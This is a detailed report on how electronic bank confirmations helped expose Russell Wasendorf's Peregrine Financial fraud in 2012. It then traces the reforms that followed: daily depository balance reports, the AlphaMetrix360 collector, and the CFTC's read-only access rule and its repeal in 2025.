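In early 2012 the NFA stopped relying on the mail for most of its bank confirmations and began using Confirmation.com, Brian Fox's online service, in every audit of a broker whose bank belonged to the service's network. Fox attributes the switch to the collapse of MF Global in October 2011, and Roth testified that a committee the self-regulators formed after the collapse soon saw that they needed better technology to monitor customers' money. But when Senator Charles Grassley asked why the NFA had still relied on faxes in 2011, the NFA told the Senate Agriculture Committee in writing that it had switched because paper confirmations took a lot of labor and could delay an audit.

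Neither explanation mentions forged confirmations. The NFA seems to have adopted the method that unsettled Wasendorf largely for convenience.

### How an electronic confirmation worked

An electronic confirmation asks the bank for the same balance as a paper one, but the service decides where the request goes. Its chief executive, Chris Schellhorn, explained the checks on each side in Banking Exchange's *Online confirmation thwarts fraud, lowers errors*. Combined with the NFA's evidence and accountants' descriptions, his account gives these steps:

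1. The auditor logs in and enters the client, the bank, the account number and the date. The service has already checked that she is a genuine auditor, so the bank does not have to judge a stranger's letterhead. In the Peregrine examination, the NFA did this data entry itself.

2. The client authorizes the bank to answer. CPA Practice Advisor (2010), a magazine for accountants, describes a digital client signature that replaced the signature on paper. In a patent application for a system of this kind, the European Patent Office's *Systems, Methods and Computer Readable Medium Providing Automated Third-Party Confirmations* (2009), the client gives the auditor a number that serves as evidence of consent.

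3. The service passes the request to an employee whom the bank has designated to answer such requests. The client does not supply an address, and neither does the auditor.

4. The bank employee looks up the balance and enters it in the service. Schellhorn said that most banks in the network had a central unit for this work. A branch or relationship manager deals with the client and might have an interest in the answer.

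5. The answer returns through the service to the auditor's account, without passing through the client's hands.

6. The auditor compares the answer with the balance the client reported. The service cannot do this for her.

The service charged auditors, not banks. *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (Bloxham, 2012) reports that Fox put the price at $23 to $115 for all of a client's accounts at one bank on one date.

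### What Wasendorf could still control

| What Wasendorf had controlled on paper | Under electronic confirmation |
|---|---|
| The bank's address on the request | Lost, because the service chose the recipient |
| The balance and signature on the reply | Lost, because a verified bank employee had to answer |
| What the branch told people who asked | Weakened, because a central unit could answer instead |
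| Advance notice of a check | Kept, because he had to approve the request |
| Consent | Kept, because the bank could not answer without it |

With paper confirmations, Wasendorf could consent without risk because the form he signed went to his own post office box. Now his consent would send the request to the bank. He could refuse, but refusing to let the regulator ask about customers' money would invite closer inspection.

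Wasendorf's old ban on balance confirmations might also have interfered with an electronic request, since even a clerk in a central unit might have seen the ban and referred the request to Hope Timmerman at the branch. But Wasendorf would then have had to forbid an answer he had just authorized.

The service still cannot release a confirmation to the bank without the client's electronic approval, according to its help page *How do I know the client signer has authorized the auditor* (2025). This protects the client's privacy, but it also lets the party being audited delay the check.

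Auditors also have to trust that the service has identified the right person at the bank. Bloxham raised this problem a month after Peregrine failed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US audit firms, told her that it had no jurisdiction over confirmation services. Fox replied that his business partners and customers reviewed the company's processes, but Bloxham thought this inadequate. She also cited the risk of hacking. A false entry in the service's directory could do the same damage as the false address on Peregrine's acknowledgment letter, although it would have been much harder for Wasendorf to plant.

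### From mid-June to July 10

The NFA began examining Peregrine in mid-June and told the staff early on that it would confirm bank balances online. It had entered the necessary data by the first week of July. According to Roth, it sent Wasendorf the authorization request about a week before he approved it, which would put the request around July 1.

At the close of business on Friday, July 6, Peregrine reported that it held about $380 million of customers' money, just over half of it at U.S. Bank. Wasendorf authorized the electronic confirmation on Sunday, July 8. On Monday he attempted suicide, leaving the signed statement describing his forgeries.

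Peregrine notified the CFTC and the NFA, which immediately joined a conference call with the firm's staff. The NFA told the staff to go to the bank and get the manager on the line. The manager said that the account had held about $5 million at Friday's close, and that the NFA's confirmations from 2010 and 2011 were inflated too.

The same day, the NFA issued an emergency order freezing Peregrine's accounts and allowing only trades that closed existing positions. Peregrine cleared trades through another broker, which demanded more margin that night. When Peregrine did not pay, that broker began closing the positions, and about 98 percent of customers' futures positions had been closed by the time Peregrine filed for bankruptcy. A farmer who had hedged a crop through Peregrine was therefore likely to lose the hedge as well as access to the margin behind it.

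On Tuesday, July 10, the CFTC sued Peregrine and Wasendorf, and the court appointed a temporary receiver to take charge of their assets. Peregrine filed for bankruptcy later that day. According to *Written Statement of Ira Bodenstein* (Bodenstein, 2012), the testimony of the trustee who took over the firm, the petition listed assets of more than $500 million and liabilities of no more than $500 million. These figures are odd for a broker missing more than $200 million, and whoever completed the petition may have relied on Peregrine's false books.

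### The service's answer or the telephone call

Within weeks, Confirmation.com took credit in a press release, *Confirmation.com Selected as a Panelist at the CFTC Public Meeting* (2012), which stated that its technology had "uncovered the multi-year PFGBest fraud" (PFGBest was Peregrine's trade name). According to Fox's slides, the NFA began receiving confirmations through the service within 24 hours of Wasendorf's consent, and these showed about $6 million in the account on December 31, 2011. The bank statement Peregrine had supplied for that date showed about $220 million.

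Roth told the senators about the telephone call but did not mention an answer from the service. Roth's figure of $5 million and Fox's of $6 million are for different dates, so both can be right. Fox's figure roughly fits the overstatement that the CFTC (2013) found in Peregrine's audited accounts for 2011.

The timing suggests that the telephone call produced an answer before the electronic confirmation service did. Wasendorf gave his consent on a Sunday, and the call took place on Monday morning. To answer through the service first, U.S. Bank would have had to reply almost as soon as the working week began. The NFA would then have had less reason to send Peregrine's employees to the branch. Roth was also keen to praise electronic confirmation, and an earlier answer from the service would have been his best evidence.

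The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2012), filed the day after the call, is consistent with this, as it dates the NFA's information about possible forgery to the immediate aftermath of the suicide attempt. Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*, a report based on unnamed sources, is also consistent. One source said that Wasendorf's authorization "would quickly have led regulators to uncover the discrepancy", which implies that something else revealed it first.

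Most likely, Wasendorf's statement alerted the regulators, the bank manager gave them the balance, and the service later confirmed the shortfall. Roth's claim that electronic confirmation had "uncovered this fraud" is right only in the sense that the request for consent probably led Wasendorf to confess.

### How long Wasendorf resisted

According to Fox's slides, Wasendorf "adamantly resisted" the service for months. By Roth's chronology, he could have resisted for only about a week, between the request and his consent, or about three weeks if he began objecting as soon as the examination started.

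In August 2012 Fox had given a shorter period, telling Bloxham that the NFA had begun to press Wasendorf forcefully in the weeks before the suicide attempt. In the slides, which date from October or later since they mention the guilty plea, he described months of resistance.

The accounts can be reconciled. Fox says the NFA told all its brokers that it would require the service in future audits. If it did so when it adopted the service early in the year, Wasendorf could have worried or complained about it for months before anyone asked him to authorize a particular request. But none of the accounts describes a refusal before June.

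Fox and Roth both had reasons to slant the story. A long struggle made Fox's product look more effective, while months of resistance would have raised the question of why the NFA had waited. The source quoted by Fox Business supports the claim that there was some resistance, saying that the NFA "started getting suspicious" because of it. Yet Roth never told the senators that his staff had suspected anything, even though he was defending his staff against the charge that they had missed every warning. The evidence best supports a delay of one to three weeks.

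### Who deserves the credit

The NFA's chairman, Chris Hehmeyer, said of its auditors, "They are the ones that uncovered this whole thing", as quoted by RCM Alternatives. He argued that the NFA had stopped the fraud by insisting that Wasendorf authorize electronic confirmation. farmdoc daily (2016) also credits the switch from paper, and the timing strongly supports the connection. Wasendorf had kept up the forgeries for nearly twenty years, and he confessed the day after he gave up control over who would answer the NFA's requests to confirm balances.

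Hehmeyer also said that the fraud "could have gotten a lot bigger", but this is less convincing because the gap between the reported and real balances had grown by less than $10 million since March 2011. At that pace, it would have taken years to become much larger.

RCM Alternatives disputed the NFA's claim with a passage from the Berkeley review. An NFA director had told the reviewers that Bank of America sent a letter after 2008 saying it would no longer accept paper confirmations. RCM Alternatives concluded that outsiders had forced electronic confirmation on the NFA years before it exposed Wasendorf's fraud.

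The service's own history supports part of this. Starting in 2008, four of the ten largest US banks required it for all confirmation requests, according to *Cloud-Based Audit Security Service Confirmation.com Sees Rapid Bank Adoption in 2014*. Fox told Bloxham that 25 banks required it by August 2012. The NFA therefore probably knew for some years that large banks had found a safer method, but it kept mailing Peregrine's forms to Post Office Box 706.

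But Bank of America could refuse paper confirmations only for its own accounts. Nothing suggests that U.S. Bank also refused them, and Timmerman completed the NFA's form by hand in 2011. Electronic confirmation reached Peregrine because the NFA decided in 2012 to use the service at every participating bank, which was more than Bank of America had demanded. The NFA deserves credit for that decision, though it should have made it sooner.

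Grassley thought even this gave the NFA too much credit. He told Roth that the fraud was plain forgery, not an elaborate scheme, and that auditors could have found it by calling the bank. In its written reply, the NFA conceded that it had not called U.S. Bank about the two conflicting balances in May 2011 and said it wished it had followed up. It also confirmed what the Wall Street Journal's anonymous source had said about the replacement, which arrived as a two-page fax, apparently on U.S. Bank letterhead, with a cover note calling it a corrected confirmation.

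Grassley's argument is strong for 2011, when the NFA had a reason to call the bank and knew the name of an employee there who had just given the true balance. It is weaker for other years, when the ban on confirmations might have stopped a caller. On July 9, 2012, Peregrine's own employees went to the bank to ask about the balance, and Wasendorf could not object.

The NFA also rejected the claim that it had ignored earlier tips. It searched its records for the 2004 customer letter and the 2009 anonymous complaint and found neither. It said the reporter who had written about them declined to provide copies. The existence of the warnings therefore remains unproven.

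Because Wasendorf confessed, the NFA's auditors did not have to detect the fraud from the bank's reply. If he had authorized the request and said nothing, the NFA would probably have received the true balance within days, but its auditors would still have had to notice the difference and reject any "correction" that came by another route. They had failed to do both a year earlier.

### The loss and the criminal case

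If the rest of the $380 million that Peregrine reported existed, its customers had about $160 million left, or a little over 40 cents on the dollar. They could claim the remainder from Peregrine's other assets, but only alongside its ordinary unsecured creditors. According to Fox's slides, former customers still could not access more than 60 percent of their frozen funds by late 2012. Debbie Stabenow, the committee's chairwoman, told the Senate hearing that some of them had moved to Peregrine after losing access to their money at MF Global.

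Federal agents arrested Wasendorf on July 13, 2012, on a charge of lying to regulators. On September 17 he pleaded guilty to mail fraud, embezzlement, and making false statements to the CFTC and the NFA.

At his sentencing on January 31, 2013, Wasendorf apologized to investors and employees and said, "I feel I fully deserve whatever sentence I am given", according to Fox Business' *Peregrine Financial's ex-CEO sentenced to 50 years in jail*. Chief Judge Linda Reade told him he had knowingly caused "staggering losses" and had lacked the courage to stop sooner and admit his company had been a failure from the start, according to CBS News' *Ex-CEO sentenced to 50 years for stealing $215M*.

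Reade sentenced Wasendorf, then 64, to 50 years in prison, the most the law allowed. Investment Executive reports that she also ordered him to forfeit $100 million and pay $215.5 million in restitution to more than 13,000 victims. She said they would probably never recover all of it.

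## From one confirmation to daily bank reports, 2012 to today

On July 17, 2012, eight days after U.S. Bank's manager revealed how little was in Peregrine's account, a committee of self-regulators voted unanimously to start confirming all brokers' segregated bank accounts electronically at once. The committee included the NFA, CME Group and three other exchange operators (CME Group, 2012). Two weeks later, Roth told the Senate that the work would be finished within another week or so and should help ensure that "another Peregrine is not lurking in the industry".

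The check probably found no other fraud like Peregrine's. When Roth returned to the Senate in July 2013 to describe the reforms, the only failures he mentioned were Peregrine and MF Global. But the check showed only what each account held on one date. The NFA still used electronic confirmations just once a year, during its examination, so a broker that passed in August could empty the account in September, months before the next confirmation.

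### A login for the regulator

The committee also wanted regulators to be able to check the accounts directly. On August 16 the NFA's board approved a rule that required each broker to give its self-regulator what the NFA called "view-only" access to every segregated bank account, and to the separate accounts for customers who trade on foreign exchanges. Finance Magnates carried the announcement, in which Roth said self-regulators could check any balance at any time "without asking the firm or the bank". The NFA formally proposed the rule on August 21, according to the lawyers Rosenzweig and Brockway.

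A bank that could not offer this access would no longer be allowed to hold brokers' customer money. In 2008 U.S. Bank had kept a good client happy, at little risk to itself, by recording Wasendorf's ban on balance confirmations. Under the new rule, a bank that honored such a ban would have lost the account. Honest brokers also had a reason to press their banks to offer access, because otherwise they would have to move their customers' money.

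The plan had one weakness that Wasendorf might have exploited, because the login came through the broker and he had already learned to fake online statements. A broker that supplied both the web address and the password could send an examiner to a counterfeit page. The examiner would need to get the web address directly from the bank, as the NFA should have done with the postal address.

### Daily reports instead of logins

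According to the August announcement, once the logins were working, the NFA also intended to collect daily balance reports from every depository and have a program compare those reports with the brokers' own figures. By late November this had become the main project, and the self-regulators had hired a company to collect the balances.

The NFA then amended Section 4 of its Financial Requirements. National Law Review's *National Futures Association "NFA" Sets Implementation Deadline for Phase 1* (2013) explains that a broker must have its depositories report the balances of customer accounts every day to a third party chosen by the NFA. Banks and trust companies were the first to report, sending end-of-day cash and securities balances from February 15, 2013. CME adopted similar rules for the brokers it supervised. As with the logins, a depository that refused to report could not hold customers'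 money.

RCM Alternatives was a harsh critic of the NFA's audits, but its *This is What Progress Looks Like* praised the speed of the response to the Peregrine crisis, while saying that the crisis should never have happened.

Roth did not tell Congress why regulators had come to rely more on the banks' daily reports than on logging in to accounts. The reason may be the number of accounts, since brokers had more than 2,000 segregated bank accounts by July 2013. If an examiner needed three minutes to log in to each one and record the balance, checking them all would take 100 hours, or a day's work for about a dozen people. In practice, the self-regulators would have looked at a few accounts at a time.

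How much that matters depends on how long a shortfall lasts. Suppose an examiner looks at a given account on a random one business day in twenty. The chance of seeing a shortfall that lasts d business days is

1 − 0.95^d.

The chance of catching a shortfall this way is 5 percent if it lasts one night, about 40 percent if it lasts ten, and practically 100 percent if it lasts a year. Peregrine's shortfall lasted nearly twenty years, so even occasional logins would have exposed it. Daily reports are more useful against a broker that takes customers' money for a few days and puts it back, or one that starts stealing the day after an examiner looks.

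| | Annual electronic confirmation | Read-only access | Daily balance report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the check | The checker, with the broker's consent each time | The checker, at any time | The depository, every business day |
| What the checker sees | One balance on one date | Balances and transactions | Every account's balance at the close |
| What the broker can predict | That a check is coming, and for which date | Nothing | The hour of the check |

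The last row shows what the regulators gave up. A broker whose bank reports every evening knows that only the closing balance counts, whereas a broker whose account regulators can log in to cannot tell when someone will look or whether they will notice an odd payment.

### The comparison, step by step

The broker's half of the comparison was already in place, in the daily statement due by noon. CME Group's *Daily Segregated, Secured 30.7 and Sequestered Statements* (2012), a bulletin from May of that year, told brokers to file it through an online system called WinJammer. The depositories' figures arrive separately. In outline, the program then has to do the following:

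1. Take R, the balance the broker reports for the close of business.
2. Take B, the balance the depository reports for the same close.
3. Work out T, the net value of items in transit. These are deposits that the broker has recorded but the bank has not, minus payments that the broker has recorded but the bank has not.
4. Calculate the unexplained difference, D = R − B − T.
5. Alert a member of staff if D is above a set threshold, or if it is equally far below zero.

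Roth outlined this procedure for the Senate in August 2012. He said that pending additions and withdrawals would account for some differences, and that the system would issue an immediate alert for any "material" discrepancy. He did not say how large a discrepancy had to be to count as "material".

Peregrine is an easy test case. Just over half of the $380 million it reported for July 6, 2012, was supposed to be at U.S. Bank, so R was at least $190 million. The table compares Peregrine's figures with those of a hypothetical honest broker, using a hypothetical threshold of $1 million. On Tuesday afternoon, the honest broker records a customer's check for $3.2 million, which its bank will not credit until Wednesday. It has also mailed a $200,000 check to another customer, who has not cashed it yet.

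| | Peregrine at U.S. Bank | Honest broker |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the broker reports (R) | at least $190 million | $60 million |
| Balance the bank reports (B) | about $5 million | $57 million |
| Net items in transit (T) | none known | $3 million |
| Unexplained difference (D) | at least $185 million | zero |
| Alert at a $1 million threshold | yes | no |

Little more than $325 million had passed through the account in the previous seven years. If Wasendorf had claimed that the missing money was in transit, he would have been claiming that more than half that amount was in the mail at once.

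A more modest claim would be harder to dismiss, because only the broker knows what it has recorded that the bank has not. The best test is the next day's bank report. The honest broker's $3.2 million will appear in the bank's balance on Wednesday or soon after, but an invented deposit never will. A broker that relied on invented deposits would need a new one each day, so staff should be suspicious if the same broker always has money on the way.

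A dishonest broker can also overstate its balances by using transfers between its own accounts. A broker with a total of $50 million at two banks might send $10 million from one to the other late in the day. If neither bank has processed the transfer by the close, together they still report $50 million. The broker can add the $10 million to its records for the receiving bank without deducting it from the sending bank, report $60 million, and point to the real transfer to explain the difference. It could do this every evening unless the program counts both ends of each transfer, so that they cancel out.

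The threshold also needs care. If it is too low, staff will spend their days chasing late checks. Even if only one account in a hundred had an unexplained difference on a typical day, 2,000 accounts would produce 20 alerts. A high threshold leaves room for theft, but because the hidden gap accumulates, it still limits the total a broker can hide in one account. Prosecutors said that Wasendorf began with $250,000, which would not have triggered an alert at $1 million, but a fifth theft of the same size would have. A broker with twenty accounts could hide almost $20 million by keeping each gap just under $1 million, unless the program also added up the gaps.

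Daily reports would also have exposed the forged correction of May 2011. Wasendorf had to replace only one accurate report then, and he did it with a two-page fax. If the bank had reported every evening, the NFA would have seen the balance of about $7 million again the next day and the day after that.

### What matching balances can hide

Suppose a broker asks a new customer, Evans, to wire $10 million to an account the broker has never disclosed to its self-regulator. The bank has no instruction to report the balance, so it doesn't. The broker also leaves the account out of its own report, so the program finds no difference between the bank and broker reports.

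This works only if the broker also leaves Evans out of its customer records. If it records the $10 million it owes Evans but reports no matching money, its segregation calculation will be $10 million worse. A broker using a secret account must therefore falsify its debts as well as its assets.

Regulators have some protection against secret accounts. FIA notes that brokers must file a list of all their depositories, with the amount at each, on the fifteenth and last business days of every month. A self-regulator can use the list to find a depository that is sending no reports, which would expose an invented bank. But the broker writes the list and would leave out the account that received Evans's money. An examiner would be more likely to find that account by asking customers where they had sent their deposits.

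A broker can also understate its debts without a secret account, as in the earlier example where it deleted Cole's balance and withdrew the same amount from the bank. More frequent bank reports don't detect this, because each report is correct. FIA warns that even the stronger protections for customers who trade swaps could fail if a bankrupt broker's books were inaccurate.

Closing balances also don't show what happens during the day. A broker could take $30 million from the customers' account each morning to pay its own debts, then borrow enough to replace it by evening. The bank would report the right balance every day until the broker could no longer find a lender. That evening's report would show the shortfall, but the customers' money would already be gone. An examiner with read-only access could see such payments if they checked the transactions as well as the balance.

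A September 2012 rule addresses part of this danger. Before a broker withdraws more than 25 percent of its own excess from the account in one day, other than for its customers, a senior official must approve the withdrawal in writing. The broker must notify regulators immediately afterward. These requirements discourage honest firms from running the account down too far, but a thief would not send the notice.

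Daily reporting also involves a delay. Money that leaves just after the close on Friday first affects Monday's closing balance, and the broker's statement for Monday is not due until noon on Tuesday. A broker about to collapse could do a lot of damage in that time.

### The company that collected the balances

The NFA and CME hired AlphaMetrix360, a Chicago company that gathered financial data for hedge funds and other investors, to collect the balances from the banks. The NFA and CME would then compare them with the brokers' figures. AlphaMetrix360's *NFA and CME Group Select AlphaMetrix to Provide Data Aggregation Services* (2012) announced the contract on November 28. The company had begun setting up the system early that month and expected to deliver daily data in early December, more than two months before the banks' formal deadline. It set up a separate group for the work and said it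 was discussing similar services with other exchanges and regulators.

The arrangement lasted less than a year. In October 2013 the NFA wrote to brokers that AlphaMetrix360 would stop collecting the data on October 29 and the reports would go directly to CME. Finance Magnates (2013) linked the change to troubles at the parent group, AlphaMetrix, which had delayed payments to fund managers and dismissed its chief financial officer. AlphaMetrix told clients that it was trying "to improve its short-term cash flow". A week later, the NFA gave it until November 1 to repay $600,000 in rebates it owed, according to Finance Magnates' *NFA Putting the Squeeze On AlphaMetrix*.

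The NFA's letter mentioned none of this, saying only that the NFA and CME had been developing systems to do the work themselves. That may well be true, since they could hardly have built a replacement in the few weeks after the parent's problems became public. But the timing suggests that those problems at least hastened the change.

There is no sign that AlphaMetrix360 altered a balance, and it had no access to the customers' money. But choosing it was risky, because its parent told clients that their funds were safely deposited with futures brokers, so the group had business with the kind of firm whose balances it was collecting. The NFA also supervised the parent, which ran a commodity pool, a fund that trades futures with investors' pooled money. The NFA was relying on a company whose owner it might have to discipline, and within a year it was demanding money from that owner.

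A collector can defeat the comparison by changing the bank's figure to match the broker's. If a broker had bribed one AlphaMetrix360 employee to do this, it could have faked its balances much as Wasendorf did with his post office box. Regulators can guard against this by asking a few banks directly for balances each week and comparing them with the collector's figures. They also need to treat a missing report as an alert, because a collector in financial trouble might stop working.

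Section 4 required depositories to report to whichever third party the NFA designated and did not name a company, so the NFA could replace AlphaMetrix360 by writing to its members.

With CME collecting the data, one fewer company could alter or lose it. But CME has commercial interests, since it earns fees when brokers' customers trade on its exchanges. It also runs a clearinghouse that holds part of the customers' money, so it helps check balances that it recorded itself. This is much less worrying than a broker checking itself, but if the clearinghouse recorded a balance wrongly, CME would have no independent figure to correct it with.

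### Other brokers, clearinghouses and forex dealers

In its first months, the system covered only banks and trust companies. The hypothetical broker at the start of this report had $70 million at its bank and $30 million at a clearinghouse, so the daily reports could have confirmed only the $70 million.

The NFA next closed a gap in the oversight of customer money held at other brokers. Small brokers, including Peregrine, often cleared trades through a larger broker, where they kept a pooled account for their customers, instead of dealing with the clearinghouse directly. FindKnowDo's *NFA Notice to Members* (2013), a summary on a legal news site, explains that small brokers had to sign a standard letter by July 19, 2013, authorizing the larger broker to send the account balance to their self-regulator. They also had to give the self-regulator a copy of the letter. The reports began on September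 6 and also covered foreign brokers.

Brokers still had to consent, but they now did so once for all future reports. Wasendorf had been able to delay the NFA's electronic confirmation for a week or more by not approving it. A broker that had signed a standing authorization could withdraw consent only by revoking the authorization, and its depository would then no longer be acceptable.

Roth had expected to include clearinghouses by the end of 2013, but CME Group's *Customer Account Balance Reporting by Designated Clearing Organizations* (2014) set their deadline at June 30, 2014. By then CME was already receiving balances from banks, trust companies, money market funds, other clearing brokers and foreign brokers. CME's own rule required brokers to provide access to account information "in a form and manner prescribed" by its surveillance department, wording broad enough to cover either a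 login or a daily file.

The NFA then extended the reports to dealers that trade foreign currencies with the public. Its amended Section 14 required banks holding money for these dealers to report the balances starting at the close of business on October 15, 2014, with other depositories to follow. In *First Phase of NFA Financial Requirements Regarding Use of Technology*, Zwirb (2014) objected that the NFA had rushed the change through a ten-day review and said such a significant rule needed more notice. When he wrote, banks had only about two weeks to prepare, although they already sent the same kind of report for futures brokers.

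A matching balance gives less assurance at a forex dealer than at a futures broker, because the Commodity Exchange Act does not require forex dealers to segregate their customers' deposits. Dealers must calculate each day what they owe customers and hold at least that much in assets at approved institutions. A bank report can confirm that the assets exist, but not that the law sets them apart for the customers if the dealer fails.

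By this time, CME was collecting the forex reports over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions, according to Finance Magnates. The NFA had built its own system for depositories without access to SWIFT. An established bank network makes it harder for a broker to pose as a bank, but the regulators still have to match each sender to the right account when they set up the connection.

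Roth told a House subcommittee in March 2015 that the NFA and CME were confirming balances in over 2,000 accounts every day and following up on material discrepancies immediately. He wanted Congress to require the self-regulators to keep the rule, as a bill had proposed the year before. The self-regulators had written the rule themselves and could otherwise weaken it, perhaps when brokers complained about the cost and few people remembered Peregrine. The NFA used the reports alongside examiners, and had expanded its futures compliance department by a third since the two failures.

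### The system in 2025 and 2026, and what it has caught

The daily comparison continues. The NFA's president, Thomas Sexton, told Congress that the NFA and CME received daily reports from both brokers and depositories (Sexton (2023)). FIA wrote in October 2025 that every depository holding customer money, in the United States or abroad, must confirm all its account balances to the self-regulator each day. Programs compare these balances with the brokers' reports, and any material discrepancy should trigger an immediate alert. The daily reports to the self-regulators became more important in January 2025, when the CFTC ended its separate requirement that depositories give it read-only access (Federal Register (2025)).

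FIA's *April 2026 stats on customer funds held at US FCMs* (2026) reports that 52 brokers held a record $455.2 billion of customer money in futures accounts. Another $191.7 billion was in accounts for cleared swaps.

No public case seems to credit the comparison with exposing a fraud. Roth's 2015 testimony mentions follow-ups but doesn't give the number of alerts or any examples, and NFA's *2025 Annual Review* doesn't discuss the comparison.

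This silence may mean that the system deters fraud, since a broker that knows its bank will report the true balance every evening has little reason to forge a statement. Most alerts may also turn out to be late deposits or typing errors, which regulators would have no reason to publicize. But if the system were missing frauds, the public record would look the same until a broker failed. The NFA could help settle the question by publishing how many alerts it receives and what caused them, without naming the brokers. It could also test the system by asking a bank to send a false balance and timing how long staff take to call.

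One enforcement case shows how the comparison might help with an honest mistake. On March 10, 2014, a clerical error in a transfer left a broker more than $3.4 million short of what it had to hold for customers, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Settles Charges against FCM for Custody and Reporting Violations*. Regulators should have had evidence of this by noon the next day, because the bank's balance would have been lower than the reported one if the broker's report overlooked the error, and the broker's own calculation would have shown the shortfall if the report included it. But it was the broker's controller who detected the error on March 11, and he told the bank to move more than $5 million of the firm's own money to cover it. The CFTC brought charges against the firm and the controller.

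## The CFTC's read-only access and the bank's duties, 2013 to today

The daily reports go to the self-regulators, so the CFTC gets its figures secondhand. In November 2013 the agency adopted a rule that also gave it direct access to the banks. From January 13, 2014, a broker could keep customers' money only at a depository that agreed to give the CFTC a login to the account, answer the agency's questions without asking the broker, and send it a copy of the signed acknowledgment letter. The CFTC dropped the login requirement in 2025, saying that its staff had never needed it.

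### The new duties

The CFTC wanted "direct, read-only electronic access to transaction and account balance information", and the bank had to supply any hardware or software this required. The agency had also proposed that its officials could order a bank to release customers' money immediately, for example when a broker was about to go bankrupt. Banks objected that they might be sued over any delay, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal. Under the letter, its staff could therefore view an account but not move money out of it.

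The bank must provide balances and "any other information" about the account when asked by the directors of two CFTC divisions, people they designate, or the broker's self-regulator. The broker consents when it signs the letter, so the bank needs no further permission and could not honor a ban like Wasendorf's.

This arrangement creates a new risk that a stranger could pose as a regulator to learn a broker's balances. At FIA's request, the CFTC added a clause that lets banks check a caller's identity in their usual way. It also planned to publish the names and contact details of the officials who could request this information.

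The broker must file the acknowledgment letter with the CFTC within three business days of opening the account. The bank must send its own copy to the CFTC and the self-regulator by the same deadline. If the account number or either party's name changes, the broker and bank have 120 days to sign a new letter.

U.S. Bank had given Peregrine two genuine acknowledgment letters, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders U.S. Bank National Association to Pay $18 Million* (2015), but the NFA took the bank's address from a forged one. If the bank had sent the NFA a copy of a genuine letter directly, the address on it would presumably have differed from the one on the forged letter.

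However, the CFTC left it to the broker to check that the signature was authentic and that the signer had authority to act for the bank. This is a sensible precaution when the broker is honest, but a broker who forged the signature would also vouch for it. The bank's separate copy protects customers only if the regulators know that it comes from the bank.

### Objections to the login

Eight comment letters dealt with the login. Some of the objections were practical and easy to meet. Schwartz & Ballen, a law firm, pointed out that the client, not the bank, normally grants an outsider access, so the CFTC wrote the broker's authorization into the letter. The proposal had called for access 24 hours a day. A group of depository banks replied that they sometimes shut their systems for maintenance, and the broker FCStone added that time differences would make 24-hour access hard for firms abroad.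 The final wording does not mention hours.

Schwartz & Ballen also argued that a login would not expose a false balance quickly, because a bank typically posts the day's credits and debits after the close. An examiner who logged in at 2 p.m. might see the previous evening's balance. The CFTC did not answer this objection in its discussion of the login. The objection is sound if the aim is to catch a theft within hours, but a shortfall like Peregrine's would have been visible at any time of day for years.

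New York Portfolio Clearing, a clearinghouse, raised a different problem. A clearinghouse pools the customer money of all its member brokers in one account. If the account holds $900 million for thirty brokers, the CFTC cannot tell from the bank's figure whether one of them has overstated its share. The CFTC accepted this and dropped the login requirement for clearinghouses' accounts, though their banks must still answer the agency's questions directly. A Federal Reserve Bank may sign a much shorter letter, but it must also promise to answer those questions.

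Eurex, which runs exchanges and clearing in Europe, predicted "strong resistance" from foreign banks and doubted that they could legally sign the letter. The CFTC noted that no foreign depository had written to say so, and offered to consider exceptions case by case.

The NFA, which had itself chosen the automated daily comparison over logins, wanted the requirement removed altogether.

The CFTC refused, citing "the highest degree of customer protection", but it dropped the access requirement for the self-regulators, which had said they would rely on the daily comparison. From the start, the agency intended its own login as a backup, which staff would use only when they could not get what they needed from the daily reports or by asking the bank. CME and the NFA would pass on the banks' balances every day, and brokers would file their daily segregation statements with the CFTC as well.

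### The letter in 2013 and now

Hunton & Williams' *CFTC Court Case and New Rules Establish Bank Duties* (2013), a law firm's note to its clients, reproduces the 2013 letter in full. CME now posts a later version, issued by the CFTC, that is nearly identical apart from the login.

| | 2013 letter | Current letter |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC login | The bank sets it up promptly after the account opens | No such clause |
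| Questions about the account | The bank answers promptly and directly | Same |
| Examination of the account | At any reasonable time | Same |
| Broker's consent to these checks | Given in the letter itself | Same |
| Copy of the letter | The bank sends it to the CFTC and the self-regulator | Same |
| Broker's debts to the bank | The bank may not collect them from the account | Same |
| Withdrawals | The bank may presume they are proper unless it has notice of a potential violation | Same |

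Neither version of the letter forbids the bank to tell the broker about a regulator's request. The bank may answer "without further notice to or consent from" the broker, so notice is optional. Nothing in the current letter would stop an employee from giving the broker a copy of the request, as Hope Timmerman did in 2011.

### Why the CFTC gave up the login

The CFTC's *Investment of Customer Funds by Futures Commission Merchants and Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2025), a rule mainly about the securities that brokers may buy with customers' money, removed the login clause. The agency published it on January 22, 2025, and it took effect a month later. Brokers did not have to replace the letters for existing accounts, so older letters may still contain the clause.

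The CFTC's main reason was the work involved. In March 2023 brokers had more than 3,600 active accounts at about 200 banks, other brokers, exchanges and clearinghouses. The agency had to keep a current list of credentials for these accounts and, in some cases, store the key fobs or other devices that a bank required for logging in. Passwords expired, and staff needed training on different banks' systems and regular help from the banks' technicians when security features locked them out. Some foreign banks could not offer a login and proposed to e-mail statements at the end of the day.

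If each of the 3,600 accounts had its own password and every password expired quarterly, staff would have to renew 14,400 a year, or about 58 every working day. Many accounts at the same bank probably shared a login, so the true number would be lower, but maintaining logins that nobody was using was still a lot of work.

The CFTC stored the passwords to thousands of accounts in one place, which was a risk because even a read-only login would let a hacker see balances and payments. The agency also hoped that lower costs would make banks more willing to hold brokers' customer money, which might help new brokers enter the business.

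The CFTC could give up its read-only login because the daily comparison had been working for years. According to the CFTC's *Fact Sheet and Q&A* (2024), staff would rely mainly on that system, and banks would still have to answer direct questions. Only the NFA and Eurex commented on the removal, and both supported it. The NFA said the login gave customers no "meaningful additional" protection.

Johnson (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, supported the CFTC's proposed change but warned her colleagues not to forget the failures of MF Global and Peregrine, which had led to the stricter oversight. She was especially concerned about clearinghouses that deal directly with the public. With no broker in between, there may be no broker's report to compare with the bank's.

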